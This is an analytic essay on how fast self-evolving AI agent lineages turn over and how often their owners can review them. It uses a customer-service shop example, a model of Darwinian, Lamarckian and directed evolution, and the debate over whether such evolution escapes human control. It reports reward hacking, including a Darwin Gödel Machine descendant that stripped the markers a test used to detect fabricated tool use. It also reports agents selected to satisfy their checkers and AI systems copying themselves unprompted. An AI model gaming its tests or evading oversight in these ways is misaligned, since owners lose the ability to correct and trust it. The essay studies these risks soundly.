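# How fast AI agent lineages turn over, and how often their owners review them

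## What is an agent lineage, and what does its owner approve?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as looking up an order, running code or sending a reply. Its behaviour depends on both the model and what surrounds it, such as instructions, tools and notes from earlier work. Engineers have mostly written these surroundings by hand, but in a growing number of systems a second program now revises them. For coding agents alone, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 108 methods of improving an agent from its own experience, two of them from 2023 and 75 from 2026.

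These agents form lineages. Each version is an altered copy of an earlier one, and a test selects which copies will be altered to make the next batch. This can happen with no person present. The company that owns the agent periodically reviews the lineage and decides whether to approve what it finds. How much that approval settles depends partly on how many rounds of copying and testing have passed since the last approval.

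### A customer-service agent and its descendants

An online shop might use an agent to answer customers about late parcels, broken goods and refunds. The agent's *configuration* is everything that determines how it behaves. Zhou and colleagues divide a configuration into assets, architecture and model parameters. Assets are what the agent can draw on: memory (a note that one courier's tracking page runs a day behind), skills (a written procedure for refunds), tools (the function that looks up an order) and context (the instructions and information given to the model as it works). Architecture is how the work is organised. It covers the order of the steps, the division of labour if several agents share the job, and the *harness*, which is the program around the model that feeds it context, runs its tools and handles its output. Model parameters are the numbers that training sets inside the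 model.

*HarnessCompass* (2026) counts skills, memory and standing instructions as parts of the harness. The narrower sense, which excludes them, is more convenient here because a shop may well let a program rewrite its refund procedure but deny it access to the code that issues refunds.

The parts also differ in how easily a person can inspect a change. A manager can read a revised refund procedure in a few minutes, but no one can check a change to several billion parameters by reading it. But the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a small edit to a workflow's rules can affect many later decisions.

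Now suppose that the shop hands revision to an automated optimiser, which runs on its own language model. The optimiser goes through the conversations that went badly, looks for the cause in the configuration, and writes an altered copy, called a *variant*. The alterations can be simple. *Evo-Harness* (2026) reports a retail test in which an agent failed to exchange several items from one order. It succeeded after it acquired a skill with instructions to list every operation the customer wants, choose the tool based on the order's status, and check that the reply covers the whole list.

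To tell good variants from bad ones without reading thousands of conversations, the shop uses an *automated test*, a scoring procedure that determines which variants stay, with no person involved. The others are retired, which means they serve no customers and leave no copies. A *generation* is one cycle of creating variants, testing them, and keeping or retiring them. *HarnessForge* (2026), for instance, runs three such rounds and keeps two harnesses from each. The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026) runs for up to 15 rounds on benchmarks that include simulated customer service, and a fixed rule ships or rejects each edit.

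A *lineage* is a chain of configurations, each an altered copy of an earlier one. Lineages can branch, and some systems archive old branches so later searches can return to them. A *finalist* is a configuration that passes the automated test and reaches the owner. In a *review*, the owner examines the lineage and can approve, reject or choose between configurations.

The shop combines parts of real systems. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Alibaba Cloud that drafts replies to technical-support tickets. One program sorts the agent's failures into four kinds (faulty knowledge, misuse of tools, too many or too few clarifying questions, poor tone), a second traces them to passages in the agent's skill, and a third edits those passages and saves the result as the next version. A language model scores the replies by comparing them with human experts' answers to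 the same tickets. Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of this on old tickets, starting from a skill that human experts had written. On tickets that had not been used to revise the skill, the share of replies consistent with the experts' answers rose by about 11 percentage points. In production, human support engineers read and approve each reply before it goes to a customer, but they do not approve the revisions to the skill behind it.

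At Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, a person approves each version of the support agent that is released. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, whose model learns from its own failed conversations. Each candidate version is tested on a fixed set of simulated cases (559 in the paper's experiments) and then on live traffic. An automated loop changes the model's parameters, while staff revise the skills and the harness.

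### Does this count as selection?

The vocabulary of generations and survival comes from biology, and it fits the shop quite literally. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Differing success: those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

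Lewontin argued that the population will undergo evolutionary change while the three conditions hold. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea, though he also offers his own formulations.

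The shop's agents meet all three conditions. The optimiser writes copies that differ. Each copy keeps its parent's configuration apart from the edit, so a parent that scores well tends to have offspring that score well. The automated test keeps some variants and retires others. Selection does not require scarce resources, so it occurs even though the shop could store every variant it ever made. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains in more broth than they can use, where selection still occurs if one strain divides faster.

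Lewontin's conditions do not require blind variation, so a lineage can meet them even if its optimiser, unlike mutation in nature, aims its changes at known failures. But a lineage with a purposeful editor can also change a great deal with no selection at all. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares five methods for evolving skills, and some of them save a revision without checking whether it improves performance. One requires only that the new document is not empty and differs from the old one. The changes that build up in such a lineage reflect the editor's habits. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which reports of failures that had never happened led to lasting harness rules in 15 of 60 runs.

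Many loops also produce just one candidate at a time. In Zhou and colleagues' version of this step, a candidate that passes becomes the configuration for the next round, and if it fails, the current configuration stays. The population is then only the current configuration and the candidate, and selection decides which of the two leaves descendants.

### Three powers of an owner

"The owner approves the agent" can mean that the owner has the power to set the automated test, choose among finalists, or veto a single finalist. These powers give the owner very different degrees of control over the lineage.

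Setting the test has the longest reach, since the test bears on every variant in every generation, including the ones that the owner never hears about. Keeta's records show how much can hang on it. Jiang and colleagues trained several candidates from the same parent by different learning methods, and one of them came out with the habit of passing customers to a human in the first turn. Inspection confirmed errors in only 1.88% of its cases, against 4.11% for the parent, because an agent that does almost nothing gets little wrong. It also passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases, where the parent passed 95.17%. Had the company scored on errors alone, this candidate would have gone through to the live trial. Keeta's score is the plain average of two percentages,

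S = ½ × [accuracy + (100 − error rate)],

and on that score the candidate got 56.61 against the parent's 95.53.

The same formula allows some losses. The version that went into service lost 1.07 points of accuracy, but its error rate fell by 2.14 points and its score rose to 96.07. The people who wrote the formula had decided how much accuracy to trade for a lower error rate before anyone considered the release. That trade may be a good one for a customer whose dinner is missing.

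Choosing among finalists is a narrower power. An owner who compares four configurations side by side can favour qualities that the test ignores, such as plain wording. But the owner can choose only among variants that survived, and finalists from one lineage have common ancestors. If all four inherited the behaviour of offering vouchers unprompted from one of those ancestors, the owner cannot choose a finalist without it.

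A veto is narrower still, because the owner sees one finalist and can only accept or refuse it. At Keeta the previous version remains available, so the service keeps running after a refusal. A veto works well against a fault that the owner can recognise. If the shop's manager refuses every finalist that promises refunds the shop does not owe, and never misses one, no such agent will serve customers. But a veto is a weak way to steer the lineage. It cannot bring back a variant that the test retired ten generations ago, and every refusal gives up any improvement in the finalist. An owner who vetoes most finalists therefore gets little benefit from the optimiser they are paying for.

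Owners can also use the veto only once, before revision begins. In the HarnessOpt procedure that *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) describes, a person approves the starting harness, and a closed automated loop then revises it. The loop can edit only scripts on a permitted list, and the agent's skills are read-only.

The powers overlap somewhat. At Alibaba Cloud, according to Liu and colleagues, replies that the support engineers reject feed the same failure analysis that guides the next revision, so a rejection has some of the same influence on the optimiser as the test. The usual labels only partly clarify who holds which power. Jiang and colleagues call their system "human-on-the-loop", meaning that improvement runs automatically while people keep oversight and control of deployment, but the label doesn't specify how many finalists the person sees or who chose the score.

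### Why obedient agents do not settle the matter

Even if every variant of the shop's agent follows its instructions exactly and conceals nothing, the lineage still changes, because only variants that pass the test leave copies. If the test rewards closed tickets and short conversations, a variant whose phrasing subtly discourages follow-up questions is more likely to pass than one that invites them. After enough generations, the shop has an agent that customers find hard to question, even though nobody asked for that.

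In this example, discouraging questions is an *unscored trait*, a heritable feature of the agent that the automated test does not measure but that may change along with the score. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a change of this general kind in an experiment where a program evolved the instructions of a customer-support agent. The new instructions raised the agent's F1 score (a standard measure that combines precision and recall) by 4.1 points on the cases used for the optimisation. On a separate benchmark, the rate of fabricated claims fell by 10 points, but the rate at which replies matched what the customer wanted also fell, by 4.2 points. An owner who checked only fabrication would have missed the second change.

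If the automated test reproduced the owner's judgement exactly, the number of generations between reviews would matter little, because the owner would have made the same selections. At best, tests come close to this. Liu and colleagues compared their scoring model with the shared verdict of two human experts on a sample of replies and found over 90% agreement. But a variant gains as much from a reply that the scoring model wrongly passes as from one it rightly passes, so selection can favour variants that benefit from the remaining disagreements for as long as it runs. HarnessX lists "reward hacking", in which the score rises without the work getting better, among the risks its design had to address.

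*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by what they buy, and partly because these systems could not run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, even without a sudden leap in capability or a coordinated bid for power by machines. The paper concludes that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient to prevent this.

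Two steps in their argument also apply to the shop, on a smaller scale. First, AI labour may be too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee, though the claim about speed needs separate evidence. Second, companies that maintain strict human oversight will probably be outcompeted by companies that give it up. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) illustrates this pressure with an applied scientist who took 120 minutes to tune the descriptions for one skill by hand, while an automated pipeline produced comparable ones in 3.8 minutes. A shop that wants a person to check every rewrite loses part of the time saved, which competitors may not be losing.

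*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the larger argument, along with a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, for assuming uninterrupted technical progress alongside a gradual loss of human power. The question about the shop requires only an optimiser, an imperfect test and an owner who is away for a while.

How long an owner can go between reviews before it is too long depends on how fast the lineage moves. A month is short if the optimiser takes a month to produce and test one batch of variants, but very long if a batch takes an hour. The *turnover ratio*, G, is the time between two reviews divided by the time that one generation takes. When G is one, the owner has a review for every generation. As G rises, more rounds of keeping and retiring variants rely on the automated test alone. When calculating G, a support engineer who approves a hundred replies has not reviewed the skill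 that produced them, and an edit that a program saves without testing is not a generation.

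## Why might AI agents evolve faster than people can follow?

Evolution depends on how many generations pass, not on how many years. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases its argument about speed on this point. A human generation takes decades, but several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into one human lifetime. These numbers come from a future scenario that Hendrycks labels speculative, in which AI systems develop their own successors and change their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

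A change counts as a generation only once it has been tested. A thousand changes an hour for 80 years comes to about 700 million changes (own calculation), but testing limits how many of them can be generations. The shop's optimiser may need only seconds to rewrite the refund procedure, but the shop has to run the new procedure on a few hundred customer conversations to find out whether it is better. If that takes an hour and each round starts only after the previous one ends, there are at most 24 generations a day, however fast the rewriting is.

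Copying an AI agent is also quick. Hendrycks contrasts the decades it takes to raise a capable adult with an AI system that can copy its code and edit any part of it like any other program. A useful mutation in an animal starts in one individual and spreads only through births, while the shop can put a new variant in front of every customer a minute after it passes the test.

AI agents may also evolve quickly because more can change within one generation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarises a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin gave two reasons to expect this. They thought that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves, and that evolution would then run far faster than in biology. First, the organisms would pass on directly what they had acquired, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. The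 children of someone who learns Hungarian still have to learn it themselves, but if the shop's agent notes that a courier's tracking page runs a day behind, every copy of the agent starts with that note. Second, innovation would come from design rather than random variation. An optimiser that reads failed conversations and edits the passage responsible does roughly this.

The most recent version is *Evolvable AI*, a paper published in PNAS in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. In the press release, HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Steels called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". The paper makes the same points about acquired traits and design, and adds one about recombining parts. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could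 push technology into a new phase of evolution*, this refers to merged models, inherited model parameters and adapters, which are small modules that alter a model's behaviour. A language model can also search public code for a function it lacks. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that copy resistance genes from quite different bacterial lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation.

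Recombination lets a lineage improve in fewer generations because improvements no longer have to arise one after another in the same line of descent. If one branch of the shop's lineage has a better refund skill and another has better notes on couriers, the optimiser can put both into one configuration. The combined configuration still needs testing, because parts that worked well separately may work badly together.

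### A model of three kinds of evolution

Lo and Zhao try to work out how much difference inherited learning and directed search make. Their model counts time in generations, so its results don't depend on how fast the computers are.

Everyone in the model's population chooses between two actions. In each generation one action succeeds, the same one for everybody. Those who chose it leave offspring, and the rest leave none. Suppose the first action succeeds with probability p and the members of a lineage choose it with probability f. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when f = p. If all its members always bet on the likelier action, the lineage would die out the first time the other one succeeded. The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong f is its *growth regret*:

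R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Regret is zero when f = p, and for small errors it rises with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the regret to about a quarter. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

Then the environment changes. In Lo and Zhao's main example, p rises from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already behaves as the new environment requires, and the rest still have f = 0.40. *Adaptation time* is the number of generations until the population's regret falls to a chosen fraction of its starting value, such as 1%. The *adaptation rate* is the long-run exponential rate at which regret shrinks.

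Under Darwinian evolution nobody changes, and the population adapts only because the well-suited lineage outbreeds the other. Under Lamarckian evolution the badly suited lineage also learns: it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in each generation (10% in the example) and passes the result on. Under agent-directed evolution it first produces n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum that Lo and Zhao call ρ (50% in the example). An external evaluator picks the variant closest to the target, and that variant then learns as before. Simulations gave these average adaptation times, in generations:

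| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution takes 125 generations to remove the first 90% of the regret, because a lineage that starts as one in 10,000 needs that long to become common. Removing the next 9% takes only 20 more. A lineage that learns avoids this delay because badly suited individuals improve instead of having to be replaced.

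However, learning isn't always faster. If each generation closes only 1% of the gap, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations to reach the 1% mark, more than selection alone needs.

It is natural to suppose that an optimiser that tests a thousand variants at a time will evolve a thousand times faster than one that tests a single variant. In the model it comes nowhere near this. The most favourable case is ρ = 1, where a single lucky variant can close almost the entire gap. One random variant then leaves half the gap on average, the best of ten leaves about an eleventh, and the best of a hundred leaves about a hundredth. So every tenfold increase in variants makes the leftover gap about ten times smaller. The adaptation rate measures this shrinkage on a logarithmic scale, where dividing by ten always adds the same amount. Lo and Zhao show that the exact gain from search is

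2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which grows like 2 log n. The factor of two is there because regret goes with the square of the gap.

The gain from testing more variants adds to the rate that learning alone provides rather than multiplying it. With 10% learning per generation, going from 10 variants to 100 raises the adaptation rate from about 6.1 to about 10.6 (own calculation from Lo and Zhao's formulas). Even in this best case, testing ten times as many variants makes adaptation only about 1.7 times as fast. If each variant can close at most half the gap, even an unlimited number of variants gives less than twice the rate of one.

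Extra variants can also make evolution take more hours if the shop tests them one after another, because each variant lengthens the generation. Lo and Zhao calculate that five variants per generation is fastest when testing a variant takes a twentieth as long as the learning step and the other values are as in the example. If the shop tests variants side by side instead, a generation with a hundred need take no longer than a generation with one.

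The model favours directed search. Every variant moves towards the target by a random distance, and there is only one trait, so improving it cannot make another worse. A real optimiser has neither guarantee, so the ratio of 145 generations to 6 is not a forecast for the shop's agent. But I see no reason to doubt that a lineage with a purposeful editor can move far towards its target in a handful of generations.

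### When the target is slightly wrong

So far, the evaluator has picked the truly best variant. Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a mistaken target, so search and learning both move towards the wrong behaviour.

Suppose the right behaviour is still 0.60, but the evaluator prefers whatever is closest to 0.55. The lineage starts at 0.40 as before and approaches 0.55 at the same rate as it would have approached the right answer, so the error can't be detected from the score. The lineage does improve at first. Its true regret falls to about 6% of the starting value (own calculation) and then stays there. More variants per generation would bring it to 0.55 sooner but no closer to 0.60, because the search is directed towards 0.55 and no variant ever overshoots it.

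An owner who compared this agent with its ancestor of a month ago would correctly find it improved. Only someone with an independent idea of what the agent should be doing would see the problem. If the evaluator's target were 0.30 instead, on the wrong side of the starting point, each generation would make the agent worse while its score went up.

In the model, the population as a whole recovers. The few individuals who behaved correctly from the start never change, and because reproduction still depends on real success, they eventually outgrow the lineage that followed the evaluator. This happens slowly when the error is small. With a target of 0.55, the correction is about 80 times slower than the shift towards the wrong target (own calculation, with one variant per generation).

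The shop has no such rescue unless the owner arranges one. Its automated test retires a variant that treats customers well but scores badly. Losing customers does not affect which agent gets copied, or does so only after someone looks at the sales figures. So the owner's review may be the only time anything outside the test influences the lineage.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The abstract of *Evolvable AI*, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two settings in which AI might evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

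The shop is an example of the breeder scenario. The classic example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and no one set a criterion for success. According to The Brighter Side of News, parasites evolved that left out the resource-intensive copying steps and used those of their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect cheating, deception and manipulation to arise reliably under such conditions, even among very simple systems. They consider the breeder scenario less likely than the ecosystem scenario to end in catastrophe.

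Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between the two will be hard to govern by until somebody makes it measurable. They suggest checking a deployed system for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its changes persist and pass to later versions, whether something produces variation, whether something selects among the variants, and whether it has access to the outside world through means such as browsers and cloud resources. The shop's lineage has persistence, variation and selection, and its agent can reach the order system. It stays on the breeder's side mainly because it cannot put copies of itself into service. If the shop lets the optimiser release its own winners without asking, to save a manager's time, it partly removes that limit.

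### Does selection by people domesticate?

Hendrycks concludes from this speed that competition among companies and armed forces will leave people little say over which AI agents survive, and that the survivors will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and selfish. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that this doesn't follow. They grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian, and less like the blind process that made animals selfish, the more that intelligent planners direct it. Developers can select for docility and obedience, as breeders of domestic animals did. Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger could be grave, but only if superintelligent AIs were to "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

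On this view, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that even house cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, because most of them roam unsupervised.

*Evolvable AI* argues that selecting AI systems differs from breeding animals. Breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can control the herd. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and people can control animals because they have more of it. Boudry responds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and although the computers now play far better than any grandmaster, they are no harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate has to be programmed in or come from thousands of generations of blind selection.

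The chess example is good evidence that ability does not produce ambition, but it seems weaker as evidence about the shop. A chess program wins or loses, so its test is nearly perfect, and skill at chess doesn't help it get past the person who inspects it. A customer-service agent is selected partly for how much readers like its replies, and the people and language models that check it are readers too. It could therefore get better at satisfying them without wanting to dominate anyone.

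Boudry and the PNAS paper *Evolvable AI* also disagree about who counts as a breeder. *Evolvable AI* argues that a company may select its model for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement and attackers for offensive capability. Boudry counts all of them as breeders, noting that medieval crops had thousands of breeders and no central programme. In his view, an AI bred to be addictive is harmful in the way cigarettes are, because a person wanted it to be addictive. *Evolvable AI* also suggests that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the results, is edging towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that its designers chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring.

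He is right about the benchmarks. But Lo and Zhao report that one of the machine's descendants got a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it. The designers had also set that test and controlled reproduction, yet selection still favoured an agent that none of them wanted.

In July 2026 PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's case alongside a response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). *Reply to Boudry* argues that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by what they do rather than how they work inside, and such tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. It adds that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this problem worse. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit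 prompting. It concedes that this copying was not a product of evolution, but says that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts much of the point about testing. He writes that people will probably be able to judge AI systems only by their surface features, and that this is "not without risk". But he adds that breeders selected dogs by looks and behaviour for millennia with no idea of the underlying genetics. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how near that danger is.

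### Where speed hurts a breeder

Boudry's analogy depends on a breeder choosing which dogs mate in each generation. The breeder has seen the parents, and sees their litter before choosing again. In the shop, selection happens through the automated test, before the owner looks at the results.

The effect of a later review depends on the kind of evolution as well as on the turnover ratio. If an owner reviews a lineage after ten generations, G is 10. In Lo and Zhao's example, a Darwinian population would hardly have changed by then, so its owner could still redirect it early. An agent-directed lineage with one variant per generation would, on average, already have removed 99.9% of the regret that its evaluator measures. Its owner would find it almost fully optimized for that evaluator, whether or not the result was right.

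Frequent reviews can still miss rare faults. Suppose that in one conversation out of 10,000, a variant promises a refund the shop does not owe. A test with 559 cases, the number Keeta used, has about a 95% chance of missing the fault (own calculation, treating the cases as a random sample of real conversations). Testing the next generation on the same cases won't help, and neither will reading 50 transcripts after every generation. At a shop with 5,000 conversations a day, the variant would make such a promise about every other day. The PNAS paper describes this difficulty, which would exist even if each generation took a year. Speed makes it worse in one respect, since the shop may have copied the faulty variant many times before the first complaint arrives.

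Fast evolution doesn't undermine the owner's choices if they are made often enough and based on the right evidence, and it can even help. In the model, a lineage moves towards a corrected target as quickly as it moved towards the mistaken one. After the owner changes the target from 0.55 to 0.60, about six generations remove 99% of the remaining regret. A slow lineage would leave customers with the old behaviour for much longer. But a lineage will keep adapting to the mistaken target until the owner discovers the mistake.

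## How long does one generation of agent configurations take?

Testing takes up most of a generation, because writing a variant is quick by comparison. Agents that write software or prove theorems often need longer tests than the shop's agent, because a single task can take them many minutes or hours.

### Propose, build, test, compare, keep or retire

A generation starts when the shop's optimiser proposes a set of variants, say ten. It then builds each one by combining the edited parts with the unedited ones and checking that the agent still starts. This is trivial for a skill written in plain English but harder for harness code, where one mistyped line can stop the agent from running.

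Next, every variant works through the same tasks (here, simulated customer conversations), and the automated test scores the results. The optimiser compares the scores, keeps the best variant as the parent of the next generation, and retires the others. The whole cycle takes roughly

generation time = proposal time + (variants × tasks ÷ parallel slots) × time per task + decision time.

Proposal time includes building, and decision time includes the comparison. Each parallel slot can run one task at a time.

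Suppose the shop has 100 slots and tests 10 variants on 50 tasks of 10 minutes each. The slots finish these 500 runs in five rounds, so testing takes 50 minutes. If proposal and decision together take another 10 minutes, the generation takes one hour.

More slots help only up to a point. With everything else as in the example, the formula gives these times (own calculation):

| Parallel slots | Rounds of testing | Generation time | Generations per day |
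|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.5 days | 0.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 8.5 hours | 2.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 hour | 24 |
| 500 | 1 | 20 minutes | 72 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 20 minutes | 72 |

With 500 slots, every run starts at once, and any more slots would go unused. The remaining 20 minutes cover one task, the proposal and the decision, which have to happen in order because the optimiser needs the scores before it can write the next proposals.

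More slots also don't make testing cheaper. If a run costs 20 cents, a generation costs $100 whether it takes an hour or 20 minutes. The shop pays $2,400 a day for 24 generations and $7,200 a day for 72 (own calculation with an assumed price).

Testing in stages can save time and money. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, first gave each new coding agent 10 tasks to check that it could still edit code. Agents that passed got another 50. On the main benchmark, an agent was tested on 200 tasks only if it solved over 40% of those 60 and was one of the two best agents so far.

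If the shop gave all ten variants 10 tasks and only the best five the other 40, the generation would take 40 minutes instead of 60, with 300 runs instead of 500 (own calculation). However, the shop could drop a variant that does poorly on the first 10 tasks but would have done well on the other 40.

### How fast real systems have gone

The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds and produced one new agent in each. Zhang and colleagues report that the run took about two weeks and that they spent a significant amount on access to the language model. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the main benchmark, SWE-bench, in which agents solve problems in real Python projects by changing their code.

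Two rounds ran at the same time, so although a new agent appeared every 4.2 hours on average, making and testing each one took about 8.4 hours (own calculation). An agent can't have offspring before it exists, so if every round took equally long, the run's 80 agents could span at most 40 successive generations.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that reached a higher score in fewer rounds. Each round, the system selects two parents and lets each learn from the other's code changes and failures as well as its own. It produced two new agents per round, and after 30 rounds the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 71.0%. Zhang and colleagues also used this benchmark, a subset of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked are solvable. A comparison system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine also produced 60 agents, one per round,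 and reached 56.7%.

The experiment switched to a stronger language model for the last ten rounds, so some of the rise to 71.0% may not come from evolution. But the comparison system made the same switch after the same number of agents, so the difference between the two methods is more informative than the rise itself.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 15 generations, with up to three new agents in each. The agents prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 244 problems not used for selection, the starting agent solved 12.7% and the best later agent solved 45.1%. These results come from a single run, so we can't tell how much another run would differ.

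Li and colleagues write that running time grows roughly in line with the number of generations, but their paragraph on compute cost gives neither hours nor a price. In their setup, each agent had up to 20 minutes for each of 76 tasks. When the benchmark changed, the best agent was also run on the new version to keep scores comparable. A full generation therefore needed up to 304 runs. If every run hit the limit, they would take about 101 hours one at a time, or 80 minutes with 76 running in parallel (own calculation, excluding proposals and the final proof checks).

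*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness optimiser in which a coding agent writes new harnesses for a language model whose parameters stay fixed. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. For a text-classification task, the system tested 40 harnesses, and the best averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the best existing harness. On 200 olympiad-level maths problems, a harness it produced raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used.

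| System | Rounds | New variants per round | Starting point | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 80 | 1 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Group-Evolving Agents, SWE-bench | 30 | 2 | 20.0% | 71.0% |
| Lean proof agents, unseen problems | 15 | up to 3 | 12.7% | 45.1% |
| Meta-Harness, text classification | 20 | 2 | 40.9% | 48.6% |

These round counts measure slightly different things. In the Lean experiment, a new agent could become a parent as soon as it was scored, even within the same generation. If each of the three new agents in each generation descended from the one before, the 15 generations would contain 45 successive cycles of copying and testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds could contain only about half as many successive cycles.

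Much of the improvement can also come early. By the second generation, one of the Lean agents already solved 38.9% of the unseen problems, having made about four-fifths of the eventual gain (own calculation). But an agent from generation 9 solved only 11.9%, fewer than the agent that started the run. Lee and colleagues found that Meta-Harness needed four evaluations to match what the next-best optimiser achieved with 60. This fits Lo and Zhao's model of directed search, though it doesn't settle whether such gains are real.

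The information available to the optimiser may be part of the reason. When Lee and colleagues let it see only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, the best harness it found reached 41.3% accuracy on the tasks used for the search. When it could read the full records of what each harness had done, the best harness reached 56.7%. Reading the full records makes proposals slower, but it can save whole rounds of testing.

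### When a retired variant comes back

In the shop's simple loop, only the winning configuration is used to produce the next generation. Many real systems keep an archive of earlier variants, so one that loses today can still become a parent next week.

The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every agent that runs and can still edit code. Agents that score well and have few children are more likely to become parents, but every archived agent has some chance. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. If the system had kept only agents that improved on their parents, that lineage would have ended at round 4. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that always modified its latest working agent. It did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder.

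The Lean experiment uses a simple rule for choosing parents. An agent's chance is proportional to

score ÷ (1 + number of children),

with the score adjusted for the difficulty of the benchmark. Take one agent with a score of 0.40 and three children, and another with a score of 0.20 and none. The first has a weight of 0.10 and the second 0.20, so the worse agent is twice as likely to become the next parent (own calculation).

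Weng and colleagues favour unusual agents instead. They rank agents by success rate multiplied by the square root of novelty. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of the most similar agents in the archive. An agent with a success rate of 40% and a novelty of 0.09 therefore ranks above one with 50% and 0.04 (own example).

Meta-Harness has no rule for choosing parents. Its optimiser can open the files of any earlier harness, and in the hardest setting it refers to more than 20 of them in each round. An idea from a failed harness can therefore be reused even if the harness itself is not. *WHALE* (2026), a method that improves a model's parameters as well as its harness, ends each round by choosing the best harness in the archive so far, so a round that produces nothing better leaves the previous choice in place.

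When an optimiser keeps an archive, an owner's rejection of a configuration ends its lineage only if the optimiser also removes that configuration and any existing descendants from the pool of possible parents. Suppose the shop's manager rejects a finalist because it offers vouchers unprompted. If that finalist stays in the archive, a later variant can inherit the habit and reach the next review with a better score.

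### Which parts of an agent change fastest?

Memory can change quickest, from one conversation to the next, but most notes take effect without a test and so don't count as generations.

Instructions and skills are nearly as quick to change. A program can revise a skill's descriptions in minutes, as in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, so the generation takes about as long as its test, which is about an hour in the example above.

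An optimiser can also write new harness code quickly, and the shop could put it through the same test. But harness code can fail in more ways, and its failures take more reading to diagnose. In the hardest setting that Lee and colleagues studied, the optimiser read a median of 82 files before each round of proposals, and testing one harness could produce ten million tokens (word fragments) of records. The best measured figure here is the Darwin Gödel Machine's 8.4 hours per agent, though much of that time is probably due to its coding tasks and the models of 2025.

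The parameters of a large model change most slowly, because training takes weeks or months. The most detailed recent evidence on this layer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three internal models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If each finished in the middle of its period, a new model arrived about every five and a half weeks (own calculation).

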